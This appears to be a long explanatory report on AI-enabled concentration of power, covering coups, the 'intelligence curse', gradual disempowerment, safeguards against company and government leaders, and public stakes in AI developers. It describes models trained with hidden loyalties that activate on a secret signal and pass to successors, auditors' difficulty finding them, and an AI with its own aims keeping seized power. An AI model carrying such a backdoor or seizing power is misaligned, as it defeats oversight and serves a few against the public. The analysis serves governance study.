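2. AI will be able to do much of the helpers' work, including planning, hacking and controlling weapons.
3. A few people may control the AI that can do this.
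4. Nobody else will find out and respond in time.

A leader could rule without wide cooperation by replacing people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Soldiers may refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but drones that obey only the president would carry it out. The leader of an AI company could similarly replace engineers who might object to a secret project.

Someone with access to a model's training could also give it a hidden loyalty. The model would behave normally until it received a certain signal, and then serve that person. Armies and ministries would install the model themselves, believing it to be safe. If the model later helped train its successor, it might pass the loyalty on.

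A group could also have exclusive access to a model much stronger than anyone else's. Developers often use new models internally before releasing them, and Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Such limits can keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but they also mean that fewer people can use it or check what others do with it.

Exclusive access to a strong model is much more valuable with a lot of compute, because a group with few chips can run only a few copies. But the group may not need a large share of a company's chips. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute that year roughly evenly between research and serving customers. By the GPT-5 figures above, 1% of the total would support 29,000 to 290,000 AI workers. A leader could take that much from research without customers noticing.

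Rival owners of compute are one obstacle to a small group seizing power with AI. Google, the largest owner, had about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A company whose leader attempted a coup would face competitors with similar models and, together, far more compute. But those competitors could help stop the coup only if they learned of the plan in time and wanted to, and a head of government could order them not to interfere.

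A small group would also need physical force, which computing power alone doesn't provide. Police can enter a data centre or cut its power, and even a site with its own gas turbines, such as xAI's Colossus, depends on a fuel supply. To replace soldiers, the group would need large numbers of drones or robots, and the factories that make them are hard to hide. This is a strong objection for now, but it will weaken if armies automate their own forces, because a plotter could then take over machines that already exist.

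Wide access to good models would help defenders find software flaws and expose propaganda. But defenders with the same model as an attacker and a thousandth of the compute could do only a thousandth as much work. An attacker who needs to find one flaw also has an advantage over defenders who must protect thousands of systems. Public access to models is therefore useful mainly if hospitals, courts and opposition parties can also get enough compute to run them.

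A plotter would also have to trust the AI. One participant in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that someone who used AI to take over a country could not easily use people to control that AI at the same time. If the AI had aims of its own, it might keep the power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but it makes a careless plotter's attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

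### When states no longer need taxpayers

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that ordinary people could lose their influence without anyone breaking the law. They say states and companies look after people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten a leader's position by voting or rebelling. If AI could do almost all work more cheaply, people would no longer bring in much money. States would live on taxes from AI companies, and those companies would have little reason to hire anyone. Drago and Laine conclude that states and companies would stop investing in people, who would then lack the money to demand anything.

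They compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with plentiful natural resources to have worse governments or poorer citizens than similar countries without them. A rentier state lives mainly on income from such a resource. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, the economist Hossein Mahdavy wrote in 1970 that governments with oil income could do without taxes, bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

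Rulers with similar oil wealth have behaved differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each country's autocrat had been in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that rulers share more of the money when they fear a revolt.

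Norway avoided the curse. It was a stable democracy with an honest, capable civil service before it found oil. The fund that invests its oil income is now worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian.

Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews hundreds of studies and finds strong evidence that oil helps autocracies survive. At the time of the review, no autocracy with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become a democracy since 1960. Ross also cites an analysis combining 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil harmed democracy. But the effect appears only after the 1970s, and oil and gas are the only resources that studies consistently link to less democracy. Studies of existing democracies have produced conflicting results on whether oil weakens them, strengthens them or does neither.

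Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil states might be autocratic for other reasons, such as their earlier history. They followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no resource curse. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the data and agreed that there might have been no curse before the 1970s, but found a pronounced one since about 1980. They attributed the change to events of the 1970s that allowed governments in developing countries to capture oil income.

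Researchers still disagree about which countries the curse affects. Smith and Waldner think it is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula and that oil may have modestly helped democracy elsewhere. In Latin America, dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it, according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*. By contrast, Andersen, Hamang and Ross compared oil countries before and after their production declined and found that the decline led to more democratic governments (*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, 2022). Many countries without oil also became more democratic in the late twentieth century, so declining oil production may explain only part of the change.

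This evidence suggests that oil income often helps an autocrat who already holds power. It gives little reason to expect AI income to turn an established democracy into an autocracy. The finding about the 1970s suggests that who receives the money matters. AI income now goes mainly to private companies, as much oil income did before governments took control of it. A state that owned the AI companies would be closer to a modern rentier state.

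Drago and Laine think AI would have a stronger effect than oil. Oil states still need people to run their armies and ministries, and they have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. A state with AI that could do all this work would lack both reasons to care for its people. We can't test this claim against the history of oil, because every oil state has relied on human soldiers and officials.

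Compute makes AI income easy to tax. Income tax depends on millions of people reporting what they earn, but a government can find a one-gigawatt data centre on its own. A democracy could use that revenue as Norway used its oil money, while an autocrat could use it to pay security forces. Drago and Laine suggest watching where state revenue comes from. Taxes on companies provided 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

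Companies' need for customers might protect people even if nobody needed their labour. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, so most companies would lose sales if wages disappeared. Drago and Laine reply that companies could sell to one another and to rich owners, who might want to settle Mars or make themselves more secure. Such an economy is possible in principle, but many companies and investors would lose money during the transition, so they would have reason to support payments to the public. Still, companies' dependence on customers is a weak protection by itself, because each company gains from cutting its own wage bill even if all of them lose when everyone does so.

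Voting is a better protection. Democracies pay pensions to millions of retired people who do little paid work, partly because those people vote. Drago and Laine say states would have no reason to fund schools, but elected politicians would have one as long as parents could vote them out. They also expect competition to discourage generous payments, because a state that taxed its AI companies heavily could fall behind others. Their argument is therefore strongest for autocracies and for democracies where elections have already stopped mattering.

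### Losing influence without a plotter

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its user asked and no leader wanted more power. Their case runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't function without human work.
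2. AI will gradually replace people in much of this work.
3. Companies and states that refuse to replace people will lose to those that do.
4. As people's work matters less, their votes and purchases will also have less influence.
5. Losses in one area will cause losses in others, until people can no longer reverse them.

The economic argument starts with workers' share of American GDP, which has been about 60% for over a century. If AI took most of their work, people might still live well on government payments or investments but have less say in what the economy produced. In a worse case, AI companies could outbid people for land and energy until some could not afford necessities.

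Governments could change in a similar way. Politicians would still make the formal decisions, but they might rely on AI to draft laws, explain them and predict their effects. Citizens would find these decisions hard to challenge, especially if they needed another AI system to understand them. Police with AI surveillance could stop protests before they began. Each step might look like an improvement, since services could become cheaper and crime could fall.

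Attempts to fix one part of the problem may worsen another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim to have a workable plan for preventing all this.

One objection is that voters would notice and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both politics and public opinion. But money has not yet given the AI industry that much control, as its campaign groups' poor results in the November 2026 midterms showed. Voters still have influence while most of them have jobs and incomes, so they have reason to protect that influence before they lose either.

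Another weak point, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that such scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. A shortage of memory chips, a financial crisis or a political backlash could interrupt this progress and give people time to write new rules. But an interruption would delay the process without removing the competitive pressure behind it.

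Cutting off compute works well against a small group of plotters but poorly against gradual dependence on AI. If hospitals, tax offices and food suppliers all relied on AI, switching off the data centres would hurt the people it was meant to protect. Measuring dependence early would be more useful. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Records of compute use could show, while replacing the AI is still affordable, which public services would stop if a supplier failed.

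### Safeguards against a company's leader

Safeguards against a seizure of power have to work against the people who normally run the AI systems. The chief executive of an AI company can approve training runs, assign chips and dismiss employees who object. The proposals discussed here would limit what such a person could do alone.

One check is to require several people to approve certain actions, such as changing a model's training, copying its weights or running it without safeguards. A chief executive could easily get around this if all the approvers worked for him. Getting around it would be harder if the software required a key from an outside auditor and another from the cloud company that owned the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so they could set up such an arrangement fairly easily. Google owns its chips, so it would need to give an outside body real control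 over part of its system.

Developers could also train models to follow the law even when the person in charge orders otherwise. A model might refuse to help hack an election office and report the request to the board. But a leader could train a version without this restriction, so the restriction helps only if he needs other people's approval to change the training.

Auditors could look for hidden loyalties by examining a model's training data, studying its internal workings and testing it with many prompts, including some that appear to come from the company's leaders. They might still miss a loyalty that only a secret signal activates. They are more likely to find one if they can follow the whole training process, because a culprit then has to hide the change to the model as well as its effects. Leading developers promised in December 2026 to hire outside auditors, but a general safety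 audit won't necessarily include a search for hidden loyalties.

Disclosing compute use would make a secret project harder to run. Reporting only the total would not be enough, since 1% of OpenAI's compute could support tens of thousands of AI workers. Auditors would need logs of which teams used the chips and for what kind of work. The logs could stay confidential to protect trade secrets, as long as the leader could not edit them.

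These measures could constrain a company's leader quite well, because courts and police can enforce them. A small group inside the company would have to deceive or overpower several outside bodies while the state could still reach its data centres.

### Safeguards against a head of government

The same measures are much weaker against a head of government, who already commands soldiers and police and can often replace the officials meant to supervise him. Rules that require several approvals help only if some approvers answer to a legislature or court. American practice is far from this. For example, neither Congress nor a judge had to approve the Commerce Department's order shutting down two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

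A model that follows the law over its operator's orders could refuse to help a president cancel an election. But the legality of many orders is unclear, and courts may take months to decide. The model would not restrain anyone if it accepted every official legal opinion, but refusing too readily could leave an army helpless in a real emergency. Developers could begin with clear cases, such as an attempt to arrest legislators before a vote.

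The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government could resist AI models that refuse unlawful orders. The appeals court viewed trained refusals as a form of manipulation. If that view stands, the government could exclude a supplier because its models refuse orders, whether or not those orders are lawful. Congress could pass a law protecting refusals of unlawful orders.

Audits work against a head of government only if he can't choose the auditors or classify all their findings. If the army's rules openly required an AI system to obey the president in every case, the system would pass an audit for hidden loyalties and still be dangerous. Legislators would have to check whom the system was required to obey as well as whether it had hidden loyalties.

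Public disclosure has limits too, because governments have good reasons to conceal some military and intelligence work. Agencies could report the figures to a legislative committee in secret, including how much compute each agency used and which jobs AI had replaced. The White House has refused to publish even its rules for testing AI models, which suggests that the law would have to require such reporting.

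The best protection against a head of government may be to keep control of compute and military force divided. Several independent companies could supply the armed forces, while separate commanders and human soldiers kept control of enough weapons to stop an unlawful order. This would cost more and slow some decisions. A national project that put most frontier compute under one chain of command would make the division harder to maintain.

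## Public stakes, nationalisation and a single national project

A share in a company normally gives its owner income rights, which are a claim to part of the profits, and control rights, which are a say in what the company does, usually through votes for its board of directors. Companies often separate the two. For example, Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry almost no votes.

A government can also receive income from a company without controlling it, or have some control without receiving income. The federal corporate income tax entitles the US government to 21% of a company's taxable profits, much as if it owned 21% of the shares, but gives it no vote. In 2025 the government took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some of the company's decisions but pays it no dividends. The proposals for AI companies differ in how much income and control they would give the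 government.

| Arrangement | Income for the public | Government control |
|---|---|---|
| Passive public fund, as OpenAI proposes | A small share of the companies' gains | Little or none |
| Voting shares with board seats, as Senator Bernie Sanders proposes | Half | Enough to block decisions, but not to make them alone |
| Full nationalisation | All profits and losses | Complete |
| National project that merges developers | Depends on the contracts; private shareholders could keep the profits | Nearly complete, over research, compute and releases |

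A national project could therefore give a government more power than a 50% stake would, without bringing in any money.

### The American debate in 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. The fund could invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, according to Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI left open who would pay for it. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

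On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the government 5% of its shares. OpenAI's executives suggested that other leading AI companies do the same and that the shares go into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil income (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). At the time, OpenAI was waiting for the administration to approve the wide release of GPT-5.6. The administration later approved it, and no public evidence links the approval to the offer. But Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a government with a stake would have a financial interest in such decisions.

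Sanders had introduced a much larger plan on June 18. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies, payable in shares. It would cover any company with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, according to a summary of the bill. Smaller companies would owe the tax once they reached that level of sales. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off their AI operations.

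A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate the members from a list that Congress provides, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it would need another shareholder's support to pass its own. Sanders also wants the government to have equal representation on company boards (Sanders, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, New York Times).

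Unusual share structures would complicate this. The bill takes half of each kind of share, but a single share carries the majority vote held for Anthropic's founders, and the summary does not explain how the bill would divide that share.

President Trump prefers voluntary deals. In June he talked of making the public a partner of the AI companies, and said he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics (Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*). His model is the Intel deal of August 2025, in which the government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker for $8.9 billion. It paid with $5.7 billion in grants it had promised Intel but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure chips, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026).

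The US government's stake in Intel is passive and carries no board seats. But days before the deal, Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign, so a government can pressure a company without having control rights. Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, and Trump has put the government's gain at about $60 billion. Other chip companies' shares rose too, so the gain is weak evidence that the government invests well.

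By early December 2026, the US government had not announced a stake in any frontier AI developer. In an interview on September 28, Trump ruled out nationalising the developers but said "I might" about taking shares in them (Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company. On November 23, Trump said he would have loved a stake in Nvidia but worried about lawsuits. The government now holds stakes in 41 companies, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

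The Intel deal used money Congress had already approved for chipmakers, but a deal with AI developers would probably need a new law. Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call (2026), and it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Some Democrats want to investigate the stakes the government already owns. The public seems more enthusiastic. In a June survey, about seven in ten Americans favoured making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*).

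### What each American would receive

The yearly payment from a fund depends on four numbers:

payment per person = value of the companies × public share × yearly payout rate ÷ population

OpenAI's latest funding round values it at $1.25 trillion, so a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, it would distribute about $3.1 billion annually, or about $9 to each of 345 million Americans.

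Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says his proposed fund would be worth about $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The fund would own half of the companies, so they would have to be worth about $14 trillion together. The table applies the same 5% payout to three stakes.

| Stake | Value | Paid out each year | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $62.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $9 |
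| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $35 billion | $100 |
| 50% of the same companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,000 |

Sanders's arithmetic is therefore right at those valuations. For a 5% stake to pay everyone $1,000, the companies would have to be worth about $138 trillion, more than four times the yearly output of the American economy.

Alaska's fund can pay each resident $1,200 in 2026 because it has $91 billion for about 740,000 people, or roughly $123,000 each. The OpenAI stake would come to $181 per American.

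The source of $350 billion a year in cash is less clear. A fund can pay its dividend out of what companies pay their shareholders, or it can sell shares. The four largest hyperscalers together had only $62 billion of free cash flow in a year, so even if they paid out all of it, the fund's half would cover less than a tenth of the dividend. Nvidia has more cash to spare, but probably not enough to cover the rest.

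The fund would gradually give up control by selling shares. If it sold 5% of its holdings every year, its 50% stake would shrink to about 30% in ten years. Sanders promises both a large payment and a lasting say in how companies develop AI. The fund could not deliver both unless the companies started paying large dividends.

Even $1,000 would replace little of a worker's lost wages. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the British magazine Prospect, so $350 billion would equal about 3% of their pay. A fund could give more to people who lose their jobs, but the law would have to provide for that. Schena notes that income from the government's current shareholdings goes to the government with no specific use assigned.

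### The case for public ownership

Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former economist at the International Monetary Fund, argued in May 2026 for nationalising parts of the AI industry. The Business Times' *Who should own AI?*, a reply to their article, describes three of their arguments:

- AI could help someone attack a power grid or design a deadly pathogen. States control nuclear technology because it is similarly dangerous.
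- A few companies are building systems on which whole economies may depend, and their wealth can become political power.
- Public money paid for much of the research behind AI, and the models learned from data that everyone helped create. The public therefore deserves part of the profits.

The fairness argument supports only income rights, and taxes could provide similar income. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, responded to OpenAI's offer by writing "JUST. TAX. THEM." But a tax on profits raises nothing from a company that makes losses. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. A stake lets the public share in a company's rising value before the company makes a profit.

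Lichtenberg objects that a stake in companies with such losses amounts to a bailout. That would be true if the government bought new shares, because the companies would receive public money, but not if they gave the shares away or paid them as a tax. Those shares might become worthless, but the public would not have paid for them.

A government can make AI safe only if it can control it. According to the reply in The Business Times, a government can restrict access to uranium but not to AI, which is code that has already spread to millions of laptops. This objection is sound for open-weight models but weaker for the newest closed models, which run in data centres that a government can find and guard. By the reply's own account, the nuclear comparison works best for these closed models.

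A government can test a developer's models or stop a release without owning the developer, as the US government showed with Anthropic in June 2026. Ownership would also give it access to information that the company prefers to keep private, and the power to move staff and chips from new products to safety research. These powers are useful only if the government has people who can use them.

Public ownership would limit private power by moving some of it to the state. Sanders's commission would hold half the votes in each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI business. An owner of several competitors gains little when one cuts prices to take customers from another, so the companies might compete less. The bill directs the commissioners to promote fair competition, but also to keep the fund solvent.

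### When the regulator owns shares

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares a government that owns shares to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Such a government might regulate its own companies too lightly or favour them over their competitors. According to Quartz, Senator Elizabeth Warren worries that the government would also have a strong reason to rescue those companies.

How much this matters depends on the size of the stake. A 5% stake in OpenAI is worth $62.5 billion, less than 1% of what the US government spends in a year, and taxes already give the government a reason to want AI companies to prosper. Sanders's fund would be a bigger problem, because a safety rule that lowered AI companies' share prices by a fifth would cut everyone's payment by about $200 a year, and voters would notice. The bill forbids the fund from bailing out AI companies, but Congress could still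 rescue them with other money.

Prospect uses Norway as a warning, because the country still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic. But Norway's wealth fund invests abroad, so higher profits at a Norwegian oil company don't raise the value of the fund's holdings. Norway's reasons to keep drilling are taxes, jobs and the state's direct ownership of oil fields and companies. An AI fund could copy this design by selling its AI shares and buying a broad mix of other shares. It would then earn income with little conflict of interest, but have no control over AI.

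State oil companies are a closer comparison than wealth funds. When Norway founded Statoil, now Equinor, in 1972, it also set up a separate regulator so that the people running the company would not also supervise it. In Venezuela, the government dismissed about 18,000 employees of its oil company, PDVSA, after a strike in 2002 and 2003, and put the company under closer political control. Venezuela's oil production fell from about three million barrels a day in the late 1990s to well under one million in 2020, though American sanctions and low prices also contributed.

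*Exporting the "Norwegian Model"* (Thurber, Hults and Heller, 2011) compared ten oil-producing countries. Separating the state oil company from its regulator worked where officials were capable and political parties competed for power. In countries with weaker institutions, keeping the functions together sometimes worked better. The United States has capable institutions, so the study gives some reason to think that it could own shares in AI companies and still regulate them, provided different people did each job.

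The comparison with oil fails in two ways. An AI developer could lose much of its value if its researchers left for a competitor, whereas oil stays in the ground when engineers quit. The owner of an AI model can also change the answers the model gives and the tasks it refuses, while oil is the same whoever sells it.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worries most about that last power. He argues that government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that has already begun, and that officials could use AI to rewrite history, watch citizens and reward approved behaviour (Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). His argument applies to stakes that carry control rights. A fund with no votes would not let officials edit a model's answers, though they could still pressure the company informally.

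The Tennessee Valley Authority shows how hard it is to keep politics out of a public company. This federal utility has supplied electricity since the 1930s and now serves about 10 million people. The president nominates its directors and the Senate confirms them, as with Sanders's commission. In 2025 President Trump dismissed enough directors to leave the board without a quorum. Customers still had electricity. Electricity can't carry a political slant, but a president who could dismiss the commissioners of an AI fund might influence what models tell millions of people. The electricity industry also changes slowly, so a public utility can survive a year of poor leadership more easily than an AI developer can.

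Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, makes a broader objection in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls full ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit sharing "soft" nationalisation, and rejects both. He argues that competing companies find out which ideas work, while a government that owned part of the industry would have to decide in advance which firms and methods to support.

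Some evidence supports the claim that state ownership makes companies slower. In *From State to Market*, Megginson and Netter (2001) reviewed studies of privatisation around the world and concluded that private companies are generally more efficient than comparable state-owned ones. But most of those companies were in older industries such as telephones, airlines and steel. The evidence also concerns companies that governments controlled, so it gives little reason to think that a 5% non-voting stake would slow OpenAI down.

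Sanders's tax could discourage investment in another way. A start-up would lose half its stock on reaching $200 million in sales, so investors would pay less for a stake in it. Those who invested in a large AI company after it had paid the tax would keep all their shares. The tax might therefore protect the largest companies from new competitors. If investors expected Congress to repeat the tax after calling it one-time, large companies would also find it harder to raise money.

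Foreign governments would also have doubts about a public stake. The United States has long warned its allies against equipment from Huawei because the company is too close to the Chinese state. Quartz suggests that allies could raise the same concern about OpenAI if the US government owned part of it. They already worry about losing access to American models, and a government stake would make the companies that build them look even less independent.

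### Merging the developers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He did not expect it to seize the companies. He thought they would join more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defence contracts or a joint venture with the government, and that a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site. His argument runs as follows:

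1. AI will soon become much more capable than people and will decide which countries have military power.
2. Private companies cannot protect such systems from China's intelligence services.
3. The head of a company should not command a weapon of that kind. An elected government at least answers to courts, a legislature and voters.
4. A secure lead over China would give the project time to make its AI safe, and a strong position from which to negotiate.

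The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal of November 2024 had the same goal. The commission asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give their supplies the highest priority under defence rules. It did not propose that the government own the companies or merge them. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission offered little evidence that China's government was itself racing to build such a system.

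By December 2026 no such project existed, though the dates Aschenbrenner gave for it had not yet arrived. Even without a merger, the government had acquired some of the control he expected. It tested new models before release, bought AI for the armed forces and had shown that it could take a model off the market. Cost alone would not prevent a merger, because a project could pool chips the companies already own.

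### One project against several

Forethought, the research organisation that published *AI-Enabled Coups*, tentatively concluded in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a single project would be worse than several, mainly because it would concentrate power. It found arguments in both directions on racing and security.

| Issue | For one project | For several | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
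| Racing | American developers stop racing one another | China may race harder against a national project | Some from nuclear history, little from AI |
| Security | The state can guard one site closely | The state can help several companies, and one theft does not reveal everything | Spies have robbed governments and companies |
| Safety | A lead leaves time for testing | Competitors find faults in one another's models | One clear case for several; the rest is reasoning |
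| Power | Elected leaders decide, instead of company heads | Nobody controls all the best AI | Mostly reasoning, with some support from recent disputes |

American developers are racing each other, as their price cuts and frequent releases show, and a merger would end that race. The effect on China is harder to predict. The Soviet Union had a small nuclear programme during the war, and Stalin turned it into a crash programme within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima. China might react the same way to an announced American project. But it can already see that American companies have far more compute, so the announcement might not add much to its fears.

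The history of the Manhattan Project also casts doubt on Aschenbrenner's hope that a project with a safe lead would slow down. The United States started the project because it feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, yet the work continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left on moral grounds at that point. This is only one case, and the United States was still at war with Japan. But people who have built a large organisation to reach a goal may not want to pause when they are close.

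Governments and private companies both have poor records on security. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Manhattan Project's Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was closely based on it. In 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Aschenbrenner is probably right that companies need the government's help against foreign spies, but the government could help several companies at once.

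Several developers can also check one another's work, as Amazon's researchers did with Anthropic's Fable 5. A single project could employ its own testers, but they would report to the people whose work they criticised. However, a developer with no competitors could delay a model for months without losing customers. No frontier developer has been in that position, so nobody knows whether it would do so.

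The disagreement over power is about whether to rely on a government's internal checks or on having competitors. Aschenbrenner relies on the courts, Congress and the military chain of command. In 2026 those checks did not prevent the shutdown of Anthropic's models, and the company got only part of what it wanted through them in its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and sue because it was a separate company. In a merged project, its staff could only have objected to their superiors or resigned.

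Competition does not fully protect against misuse either, because the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models with those of companies that accepted its terms. Still, a leader who wanted to misuse AI would have to persuade or bypass several companies instead of one. Forethought accepts that a merger might happen anyway and recommends work that would help whether or not it does, such as better security and rules about who can use the most capable models.

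The Manhattan Project is also a poor guide to how a merger would work. It made one product for one customer, and no private nuclear industry existed before it. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. ChatGPT alone has about 1 billion users, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). A national project would have to keep serving them, which would take up many of its chips, or cut them off and lose the revenue that now pays for those chips.

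Reversing the decision could take years. In 1946 Congress made the government the sole owner of nuclear fuel and of almost all reactors. It did not let private companies own reactors until 1954, or the fuel until 1964.
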